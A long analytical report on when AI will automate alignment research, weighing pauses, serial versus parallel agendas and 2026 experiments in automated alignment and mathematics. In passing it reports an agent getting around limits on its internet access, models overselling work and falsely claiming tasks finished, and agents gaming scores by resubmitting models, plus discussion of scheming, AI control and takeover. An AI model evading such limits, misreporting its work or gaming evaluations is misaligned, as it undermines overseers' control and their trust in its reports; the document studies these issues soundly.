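These forecasts assume that nobody slows down on purpose, but some companies have briefly done so. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should coordinate its pace. He hoped this could gain an extra year or two.

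How much that time helps a serial agenda depends on when it comes. If the whole industry delays automated research by two years, people get two more years of work. In the early and fast profile, that brings the agenda to 4.5 serial years, far short of the 12 it needs. If the industry instead lets automated research arrive and then stops building stronger models for two years, the window grows from six months to two and a half years, and AI researchers supply 12.5 serial years, enough to finish the agenda. A one-year stop at that stage would leave it 4.5 serial years short.

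The second case works only if the AI researchers keep running during the pause. A pause in training leaves existing models available, but a company may have to stop using them as well. In September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would halt other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. An automated alignment researcher that can't run code or look anything up would be of limited use. If the AI researchers stop too, the agenda gains only two years of human work from a two-year pause.

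A company is most likely to pause for safety when it has lost confidence in its models, which is also when it has least reason to trust the alignment research those models do.

A pause by one company gives alignment researchers no extra time if a competitor builds transformative AI on the original date. A longer pause can also lose some of its effect after it ends. Ord told Wiblin that during a moratorium, chips could pile up and many developers could advance to just below the forbidden level, ready to race when it lifts. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed making slowdowns easier to verify by having companies publish how well their models predict text after initial training. Outsiders could then see whether progress in initial training had slowed, but they could miss gains from later training.

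Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas society would have to find a compelling reason to lift a moratorium. The difference is large for serial research. A two-year pause gives researchers only two more years and may end one year before the theory is ready. A moratorium that lasts until somebody can show that alignment works has no fixed end date, so even an agenda that needs 25 years could finish.

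Cotra suggests the less drastic step of moving AI labour from capabilities research to safety work once an intelligence explosion begins. This would lengthen the window and get more safety work done during it. She admits that the leading company has little selfish reason to do this, because its competitors could catch up. The plan would also fail if AI were excellent at AI research but bad at everything else. In that case, she would use that AI to train models with the missing skills, though this would take up part of the window.

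### Planning when the date could be 2027 or 2045

A researcher can't choose among the profiles by finding the best forecaster, because individual forecasters are often very uncertain themselves, as Ord points out in *Broad Timelines*. In March 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. He has since moved his dates earlier, and three months of new evidence could change them again.

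Ord also rejects waiting until the uncertainty clears, since it may last until transformative AI is almost here. He wants the field to pursue a portfolio of work. Some work should be useful even if transformative AI comes very soon, when society is least prepared and few people are working on the problem. Other work should use the extra years if it comes late. He suspects that people who work full-time on AI risk already put a lot of effort into the first kind, perhaps too much, although he admits nobody has a good view of the whole portfolio.

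On Ord's figures, transformative AI has about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, a 30% chance of arriving between then and 2038, and a 50% chance of arriving later. If the field hedges across these three scenarios, and the value of extra work on each is inversely proportional to the work it already gets, as Cotton-Barratt derived for problems of unknown difficulty, then the best split of effort matches the probabilities. A fifth of the effort goes to the earliest scenario. If work on that scenario is twice as valuable because so little time remains to add more, its share rises to a third, and the other two thirds still goes to the later scenarios.

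Ord recommends that individuals specialise while the field as a whole spreads its effort. A researcher who copied this split, spending a third of her week on urgent experiments and the rest on theory, would have to learn two subjects and would be slower in both. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord objected to blanket advice to take on only projects that produce results within a year or two. He thinks it is fine to plan for one date, as long as nobody treats it as certain and not everyone chooses the same one.

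Forethought compared three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If it happens by 2027, there will be little time to train people, spend money well or use AI researchers before superintelligence. If it happens by 2035, research groups could have grown, and a slower transition might allow funders to hire human-level AI researchers for an extended period. If it happens by 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead, and today's field would have had almost two more decades to understand the problem.

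Forethought estimated that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Leaving aside how likely each scenario is, a researcher therefore has more influence in the 2027 scenario only if she could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30–50% more in it than in the 2035 one. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can contribute immediately may well meet that condition. Funders are better placed to affect the 2035 scenario. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and the value estimates are especially speculative.

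This is a reason for the people who could most easily switch to serial research not to do so. An experienced interpretability researcher has the most to offer if AI research is automated in 2027, and a year of retraining would use up the time she has to contribute. A student who could not contribute before 2028 anyway gives up much less by starting on theory. A funder can support existing theorists without having to retrain.

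The field's growth is another reason to start serial work early. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which provides much of the money for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large, so one person's parallel work would be a smaller share of the total in 2035. An early start on a serial agenda keeps more of its value, because people who join later can't make up for eight years of sequential work by working in parallel.

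Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. A 12-year agenda with nothing to show until the end is bad for the first reason. It does better if the theorist finishes something usable every year, such as a definition with its known failures or a test that a proposed theory must pass. AI researchers could then start from her latest results if they arrive in 2027, and otherwise she could continue the work herself.

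## Researchers' assessments of what will be automated last

Forecasts of when AI will replace researchers do not specify which parts of alignment research it will take over first. The advice to move to serial work assumes that AI will automate parallel work well before serial work. The published estimates of this order are judgements by people in the field, some of whom borrowed from one another.

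The widest set of opinions is about AI research in general. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar progression, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then works more independently and eventually makes scientific discoveries. One of them, who works at a leading AI company, expected these steps to come close together, because a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. The interviewers invited 182 people, some of whom they found through papers on self-improving AI, so the sample probably overrepresents researchers who take the idea seriously.

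### Ordering research by how well people can judge it

Joe Carlsmith looks specifically at alignment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* he sorts research by how people find out whether it is any good:

- *Number-go-up research* has a clear numerical measure of success, such as how rarely a model cheats on its tasks.
- *Normal science* takes more interpretation, but experiments or proofs can settle many disputes. Carlsmith includes physics, biology and mathematics, as well as a lot of experimental alignment research.
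- *Conceptual research* has no such test, so people can only think about it and argue. His main examples are philosophy and futurism. In alignment, he includes threat modelling, formalising concepts and criticising plans that nobody can test yet.

He is most worried about automating conceptual research. If developers can recognise good research, they can train an AI to produce more of it, or at least tell which changes to the AI helped. Otherwise, the AI may learn to write research that its judges like, whether or not it is good.

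People have the same difficulty with one another's conceptual research. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. But people often have good reason to think a human colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, and may have less reason to think so of AI. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes models that oversell their work and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is one author's experience, but it suggests that AI is least trustworthy on the work that is hardest to check.

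Carlsmith isn't certain that conceptual research will be automated last. It might even be easier to automate than experimental research, since philosophers don't have to wait for experiments, and in 2025 Carlsmith already found the best models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. He also expects automated experimental researchers to help with conceptual research, for example by testing many ways for AI to help people judge arguments. The better this works, the shorter the period in which only people do conceptual research.

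### Wehner's scores for ten research areas

Jan Wehner quantified similar considerations in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* He asked in what order AI would help researchers progress ten times faster in ten areas of AI research. He thought any factor from 2 to 30 would give roughly the same order.

Wehner rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for areas that AI should speed up more easily. He weighted the factors by how important he thought they were, giving 2.5 each to the quality of feedback and to the extent to which labour rather than computing power limits progress. The other weights were 1.5 for reliance on engineering rather than insight, 1.0 for task length, 0.5 for companies' incentive to automate the area, 0.4 for the risk of sabotage by a scheming AI and 0.2 for the amount of training data.

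He spent about a week on the project. He skimmed papers, read AI-generated reports about daily work in each area, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate ten papers per area for how much insight they required. He then averaged his ratings with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own five eighths of the weight. The table shows the four most heavily weighted factors and the overall scores.

| Area | Short tasks | Engineering, not insight | Clear feedback | Limited by labour | Overall |
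|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 2.12 | 1.50 | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.00 | 5.00 | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Interpretability | 7.62 | 4.56 | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| AI control | 6.25 | 6.06 | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 7.62 | 7.56 | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
| Better algorithms for initial training | 3.12 | 6.12 | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Later training | 5.00 | 6.75 | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
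| Training data | 6.12 | 8.86 | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Efficiency | 6.12 | 6.23 | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Software for running agents | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |

Alignment theory comes last, at 4.04. The five safety areas average 5.21 and the five capabilities areas 6.45.

The predicted order of automation within safety research fits the advice to move to serial agendas, because control and tests for dangerous capabilities, which divide easily among workers, come well before theory. But Wehner took his concern with feedback partly from Carlsmith, so their agreement is not independent evidence. He also acknowledges that his model leaves out how parallelisable each area is. Theory scores badly because it depends on insight and its progress is hard to verify, and neither is the same as being serial. The model leaves out researchers moving between areas too, so it can't show whether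 the gains from moving outweigh what they lose by switching.

Leaving out parallelisability greatly affects theory's score. Theory gets the maximum 10 for being limited by labour rather than computing power, and this factor supplies 72% of its total. But on a serial agenda, extra workers mostly have to wait for one another. If theory scored 5 on the labour factor, its total would fall to 2.6. If that factor were dropped for every area, theory would score 1.6, the next-lowest area would score 3.9, and the gap between the safety and capabilities averages would grow from 1.2 points to 3.2.

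The scores also don't measure time, so theory and control could speed up a month apart or ten years apart. In one of Wehner's scenarios, capabilities research speeds up tenfold in 2030 and alignment research in 2032, but he offers those dates only as an illustration. He warns that a general advance in AI could speed up every area almost at once. The order would then be of little use to someone who needs a year to change fields.

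Readers questioned whether capabilities research would speed up before safety research. One pointed out that capabilities research also needs insight, as it did for the transformer. Another expected feedback to get slower for capabilities researchers as AI improves, because they can only tell whether a model is better at month-long tasks by setting it month-long tasks. Many safety experiments can stay short. These objections make it less likely that capabilities research will speed up first, but they are not reasons to expect theory to speed up before control.

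Wehner advises human researchers to consider concentrating on conceptual thinking, new insights and threat modelling, and to leave engineering-heavy work for AI. They can do this without joining a serial agenda. For example, an interpretability researcher could let AI run her experiments while she works out what would count as an explanation. Wehner is most enthusiastic about building tools to automate safety research now. He also wants people to turn vague safety problems into measurable ones. This takes conceptual work at first, but makes the remaining work easier to hand over to AI.

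### Africa's four categories, eight months later

Africa's forecasts from March 2026 include dates, so readers can check them against later events. He thinks five properties determine how soon AI can do a task: how easily people can check the result, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the task combines. Because these properties tend to correlate, he sorts research into four categories.

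| Category | Example in alignment | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Nearly all automated in 6–12 months; well-scoped theory perhaps 6–12 months later |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for flattery | AI can do open-ended machine-learning experiments by mid-2027, but not a whole research cycle |
| Formalisation | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | AI help roughly doubles the pace; no larger change within 18 months |
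| Strategic judgement | Deciding what the field should work on | Automated last |

The forecast for specified execution looks about right so far, at least inside the leading companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) concludes that these companies have almost completely handed over the execution of AI research and development to AI. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. Both figures come from the companies themselves and cover AI research as a whole rather than alignment specifically. People also still hold up the work, as Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

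The extra delay Africa expected before AI automates theory already looks too long for problems whose answers people can check. He based it partly on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The best model scored 37.5% on the hardest tier when he wrote, and QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

Open-ended work is changing quickly too. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Pistillo and colleagues describe an Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and people contributed little except the overall direction. That is close to the division of labour Africa predicted, but he had also noted an exception in Google DeepMind's work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a judge decides between them.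 Progress there was slow despite strong teams and access to automation, and the researchers kept running into unforeseen problems, such as AI jurors whose mistakes were too similar.

The forecast for formalisation isn't due until September 2027. Africa considered formalisation the main bottleneck because three of the five research agendas he was discussing had not yet found the right precise questions. He described the quantitative evidence on how well AI formalises problems as "Thin!" His evidence on strategic judgement was mostly that nobody was claiming to have automated it. He also called this judgement his own team's core function, and people may overestimate how hard their own jobs are to automate.

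One person Africa had heard from thought AI might match people's research judgement by the end of 2026. In November, Pistillo and colleagues found that companies had handed AI less of the decision-making than of the execution or review, and that people still set the higher-level directions. They also saw early signs of AI improving at research judgement, and report that the companies expect to remove people from the process completely between 2027 and 2028.

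If the companies are right, AI could go from doing nearly all specified work to doing everything in less than two years. Work would be automated in the order the advice assumes, but a researcher who switched now would lose the first year and have at most about one more before AI could also do the serial work.

Africa named two developments that could shorten the interval. Someone might invent a tool that quickly turns a proposed formalisation into predictions that experiments can test. Or an AI might be able to replace research taste by searching through many possibilities. The tool would also help human theorists, who would learn sooner that a definition was wrong.

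### Choosing problems to hand over

A problem isn't safe to leave to AI just because it is parallel. The Alignment Forum essay that classifies research directions as parallel or serial lists that distinction as one of five considerations in deciding what to hand over. The other four are whether work can look like progress without being progress, how easily short tasks can be split off, how directly the research helps to align superintelligence, and whether AI companies will see its value.

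These considerations can conflict. For example, many people can work on interpretability at once, but the essay describes a period when much of their work was less useful than it looked. A method might explain 40–60% of some behaviour by a standard measure, enough for an interesting paper, but the parts that matter for safety might only become visible at around 99%. A thousand AI researchers could produce such papers faster than anyone could work out that the papers measured the wrong thing. Someone who leaves such a field because AI can do parallel work may be leaving just when people are most needed to decide what to measure.

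Serial work can consist of short tasks, just as parallel work can consist of long ones. A proof might have a thousand steps that each take an hour and can't be started until the previous one is finished. Adding people wouldn't speed this up, but an AI that can only do one-hour tasks might complete the whole sequence.

Unchecked errors do far more damage to serial work than to parallel work. Suppose an AI gets 99% of steps right and every step relies on all the earlier ones. Without checks, its chance of completing a thousand steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If a computer catches each mistake immediately and the AI tries again, it needs about 1,010 attempts in total. On a thousand independent tasks, the same error rate without any checks would still give about 990 correct results.

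### Hard to divide and hard to automate

"Serial", "theoretical", "conceptual" and "hard to verify" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably to describe the work that AI will do last. In the table below, "theoretical" research relies on reasoning rather than experiments, and "conceptual" research, in Carlsmith's sense, is research whose correctness neither experiments nor proofs can settle.

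| Work | Serial | Theoretical | Conceptual | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefining what a goal is each time a definition fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proving a chain of theorems that each depend on the last, with a computer checking them | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Translating separate parts of a finished proof into code | No | Yes | No | No |
| Improving a training method through successive experiments | Yes | No | No | No |
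| Testing many forms of initial training to see which prevent scheming | No | No | No | Yes |
| Judging from varied experiments whether a model is safe to release | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests for scheming are experiments, but they are hard to verify because each one may require an expensive training run and a scheming model may hide what it is doing. Judging whether a model is safe to release also relies on experiments, but experiments don't determine how much weight each result deserves. Several people can review different parts of the evidence at the same time.

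*How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* takes general relativity from Soares as one of its examples of serial research. But Carlsmith says that general relativity wouldn't count as conceptual research in his sense, even though it was a giant conceptual breakthrough, because people could check it against observations and with mathematics. Hiring more physicists might not have helped Einstein much, but an AI that thinks much faster and can tell when its equations fail might have helped a great deal.

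AI could therefore speed up a programme of machine-checked proofs even if adding people would not. Developers can train AI on the checker's results, and the AI doesn't have to wait for experiments or human reviewers. If it worked through such steps 50 times as fast as a person, a 12-year agenda would take about three months. If a researcher left threat modelling for this agenda because it was serial, AI might overtake her before it could replace her former colleagues, whose work is parallel but hard to check.

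Most theoretical agendas mix steps that a computer can check with steps that it can't. Carlsmith notes that a theorem-prover can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that its definitions capture what people meant. Africa likewise classes finding a new proof strategy as open-ended work, and deciding what it means for one model to align its successor as formalisation.

This mixture can make a long agenda feasible for people before AI can do all of it. Suppose a 12-year agenda consists of nine years of working out what each definition implies and three years of finding better definitions. If AI does the first kind of work 50 times as fast and doesn't help with the second, the agenda takes about three years and two months. If AI could replace a researcher in four years and she needs one year to switch to the agenda, she would be about two months short of finishing when it could replace her.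 Without AI's help, she would complete only a quarter of the agenda in that time.

These proportions are invented, and the real ones vary between agendas. Theorists who already use AI could estimate their own by recording how much time they spend deriving consequences and how much they spend deciding what to define next. An agenda that is nearly all derivation is a poor choice for a researcher who hopes to do what AI can't. She will be needed for longer if her agenda is nearly all choosing definitions, but her progress will be harder to judge.

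## Experiments with AI on alignment research and mathematics

The recommendation assumes that AI will master parallel research well before serial research. No experiment has yet tested this directly, but several from 2026 are relevant. In most of them, the AI's success depended more on whether a computer could check its work than on how many steps it had to take in a row.

### Repairing known faults against a score

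Researchers can already measure many faults in language models, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to repair ten such faults in small open models.

For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agent then posted its score to a forum that the other four could read, and tried again. The rules forbade training on benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

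The best methods also worked outside the tests the agents were optimising for. On all ten faults, the top-ranked method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had up to eight hours to write one idea and never saw how it scored, whereas the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is little evidence of what the same people would have achieved with two days of trial and error.

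At the rates in the study, running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting GPUs, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

In a further test, the AI started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose its own direction in another 30. Both groups of runs did about equally well. At least for this kind of work, this counts against the multiplicative model, in which human guidance makes AI labour more productive. But people had already supplied the most important guidance by choosing the faults and the benchmarks.

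The work was also more serial than it looks, because each agent made about 30 attempts in sequence and later attempts tended to score higher. The agents finished in two days because each attempt was short and produced a numerical score. If a fault appeared only after a model had worked on a task for three days, 30 successive attempts would take three months. Chen and colleagues expect alignment progress to slow for this reason as faults get harder to observe.

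The five agents tended to choose similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one approach that dominates the published research. This did no visible harm here, since a broader range of ideas wasn't associated with better scores. It could do a lot of harm in a field whose dominant approach is wrong, because there might be no scores to expose the mistake.

In the study's experiment closest to real alignment work, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. In the main study, a monitor caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

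This evidence supports the premise that AI will soon make alignment research easy when the results can be measured and the work can be divided. It doesn't cover the research that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, where results can look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice. Chen and colleagues chose faults with established benchmarks partly to avoid that problem.

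### Open questions without a score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper. The researchers who wrote that paper then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the question.

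They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them, a topic close to alignment research. The second was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and GPUs.

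The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the graders gave the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first hypotheses were good and resembled the authors' own early ideas. When those hypotheses ran into difficulty, each agent dropped its most ambitious idea after testing it on small or artificial data, and moved to a weaker one. The agent on the first paper had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in 14 hours and then argued that no good detector existed. The agents' automated reviewer never accepted a draft, often for the same reasons the human graders later gave, and the agents responded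 by adding caveats. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Serial research depends on this step, seeing why an attempt failed and building a better one. More time probably wouldn't have helped these agents, since they didn't use the time they had. A faster model might only have reached the same dead end sooner. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged badly or got stuck on their first approach.

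The result supports the view that people will keep the work of rethinking failed projects for longer. It is a weaker reason to move to theory, because both projects were experimental. An interpretability researcher who left her field because AI can now run her experiments would give up work that AI could not do here, and spend a year qualifying to do the same work in a different subject.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, as they point out. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in most of the same ways, but used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some of them.

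### What the companies measure

AI companies have the most data on their own research, but outsiders can check little of it. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it now had an automated "research intern", which OpenAI defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

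Human direction is an important part of that definition. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to identify successful tasks and excluded those with unclear outcomes.

In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, and many of them ran several agents at once. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the result as a "parallel execution layer around human researchers". The ratio measures labour, so it could keep rising without any sequence of research steps getting shorter. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

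Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development is also self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Like OpenAI's ratio, it describes who does the work and is weak evidence of how fast the work goes. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, although Claude was already writing a large majority of its code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* had given one reason in June, which was that human review of that code had become the bottleneck.

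A theorist would need a larger gain than that. In the earlier example with gradual automation and a one-year window, her speed-up had to reach about 3.1 by the end of the fourth year for her to finish the agenda. A speed-up of somewhat less than two in 2026 would be a good start if theory benefited as much as the rest of AI research, but neither company has published a figure for theory.

### Mathematics since September

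Mathematics is a better place to look for long chains of dependent steps, which a computer can check. Math tests with known answers have stopped being useful. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was about 5% in July 2025, and by September 2026 Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI.

Attention has therefore moved to unsolved problems. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which optimisation problems computers can solve even approximately. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Even if every manuscript addressed a different problem, OpenAI published results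 for fewer than one in five.

Checking of the results is far from complete. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious.

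OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. A sign error had ruined an argument in one paper, and two more papers relied on it. Errors spread through serial work in this way when nobody catches them early.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement in a Lean proof means what it should. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean code with the written proof and found that they don't match. Hansen believes the code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

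OpenAI later announced, on 26 October, that a model had shown that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Before OpenAI released the written proof, five outside physicists compared the formal statement with the original problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof.

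Other experts have had the same trouble. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the Unique Games proof came with a Lean certificate, but that apparently nobody had understood the proof yet. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a colleague would have thrown out the paper on one of his favourite problems if he had received it as a journal editor.

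For a serial agenda, an incomprehensible proof may be much less useful than a clear one. A theorist decides what to try next by seeing why her last definition had the consequences it did. A proof she can't understand can confirm that the definition has an unwanted consequence without helping her see what to change. A short counterexample would help her a great deal. AI could therefore make deriving consequences almost effortless while leaving her with more to interpret.

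### How fast the reasoning was

OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). The problem had been open for decades, so this looks like an enormous serial speed-up.

But the 88 hours can't be turned into a value for k. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations. If the allegations are true, the 88 hours cover only the last part of the research. The spending would also imply a lot of parallel work, since $15 million would keep more than 40,000 agents running for 88 hours at the $4 an hour that Chen's agents cost.

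The age of a problem is a poor guide to how much serial work it needs. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, said that with ten Balabans "this would have been done by the 1990s". In his view, then, the problem stayed open for three more decades because too few people worked on it, and parallel labour could have solved it sooner.

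Some alignment agendas may look serial only because few people have worked on them. If two people have worked on a theory and it has progressed slowly for ten years, nobody knows whether ten people would have finished it in two years.

### Whether the questions were already well posed

These results suggest that theoretical work is easier to automate than the recommendation assumes, at least when the question is fixed. A researcher who moves to a serial agenda to prove a long series of known conjectures is moving towards the kind of work AI does best.

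Much of the evidence fits a narrower reading, in which AI finishes work that people have already set up. Experts wrote the official statements of the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills problems with great care, and the Yang–Mills proof followed a route that a person had opened. Witten thinks a solution to the other half of that problem, for which no one has opened such a route, is probably still far off. When OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, experts who spoke to Scientific American found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

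However, Infobae reports that several mathematicians suggested the model itself had posed some of the questions in the October release. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond to questions about this. On 16 October, OpenAI's models also produced a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers, which would overturn a consensus. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) names the three complexity theorists who will lead the review.

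Posing a new conjecture in an established field is still easier than defining what a goal is. The field already has its vocabulary, and a proof or counterexample eventually settles whether the conjecture is true, but can't settle whether a definition is right.

With AI doing the derivation 50 times as fast as a person, the 12-year agenda in the previous section took about three years and two months, and three of those years went on finding better definitions. Further progress in mathematics alone could save only the other two months, so the pace would depend almost entirely on how quickly better definitions were found.

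A theorist with a well-posed problem also risks being overtaken. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone because of rumours that an AI proof was coming. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), fears that even a rumour now attracts enough AI effort to solve a problem before the original project has matured. He thinks researchers may stop sharing promising directions as a result.

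Being overtaken by AI could be good for alignment. A theorist who cares only about the solution should be glad if stating her problem clearly is enough to get it solved. AI workers evidently take up famous, precisely stated problems, though Jurkovic worried that they would ignore agendas that company leaders don't respect. Tao's concern still applies if the agenda's main value lies in the concepts that people would have developed while working on the problem, and the AI's proof doesn't supply them.

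### Agent foundations

There is very little direct evidence on agent foundations. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) is one example of current practice, in which the author developed the mathematics with substantial AI assistance. The paper treats the conflicts between a person and her future selves as a game and proposes new definitions of equilibrium for it. It comes from an extension of the MATS training programme, with the alignment researcher Richard Ngo as mentor.

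In this case, a person started the line of inquiry and AI helped with the mathematics, as the mathematical results would lead us to expect. But nobody did the same work without AI, so the example can't show how much time the help saved. It also can't show whether AI could have proposed the definitions.

The mathematical tools may become available first. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of part of the October release, lists results in logic, computability and probability, all of which agent foundations draws on. A theorist who can state her conjecture in those terms can already hope for quick help. Africa expected AI to at most double the pace of formalisation before September 2027. The mathematical results are consistent with his forecast because they measure a different skill.

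It is also too early to say which kind of research AI will master first, because the unreleased model that did the mathematics may be much stronger than the models that failed on the two NeurIPS questions. A fair comparison would give the same model both kinds of task.

### An experiment to separate speed from quantity

Trammell proposed giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents stop helping. A small extension would also show how serial the problem is. Researchers could keep the total labour constant and change only how they arrange it. With 64 agent-hours, two extreme kinds of problem would give these results:

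| Arrangement | 64 independent one-hour tasks | A chain of 64 one-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| 64 agents for 1 hour | 64 finished | 1 finished |
| 8 agents for 8 hours | 64 finished | 8 finished |
| 1 agent for 64 hours | 64 finished | 64 finished |

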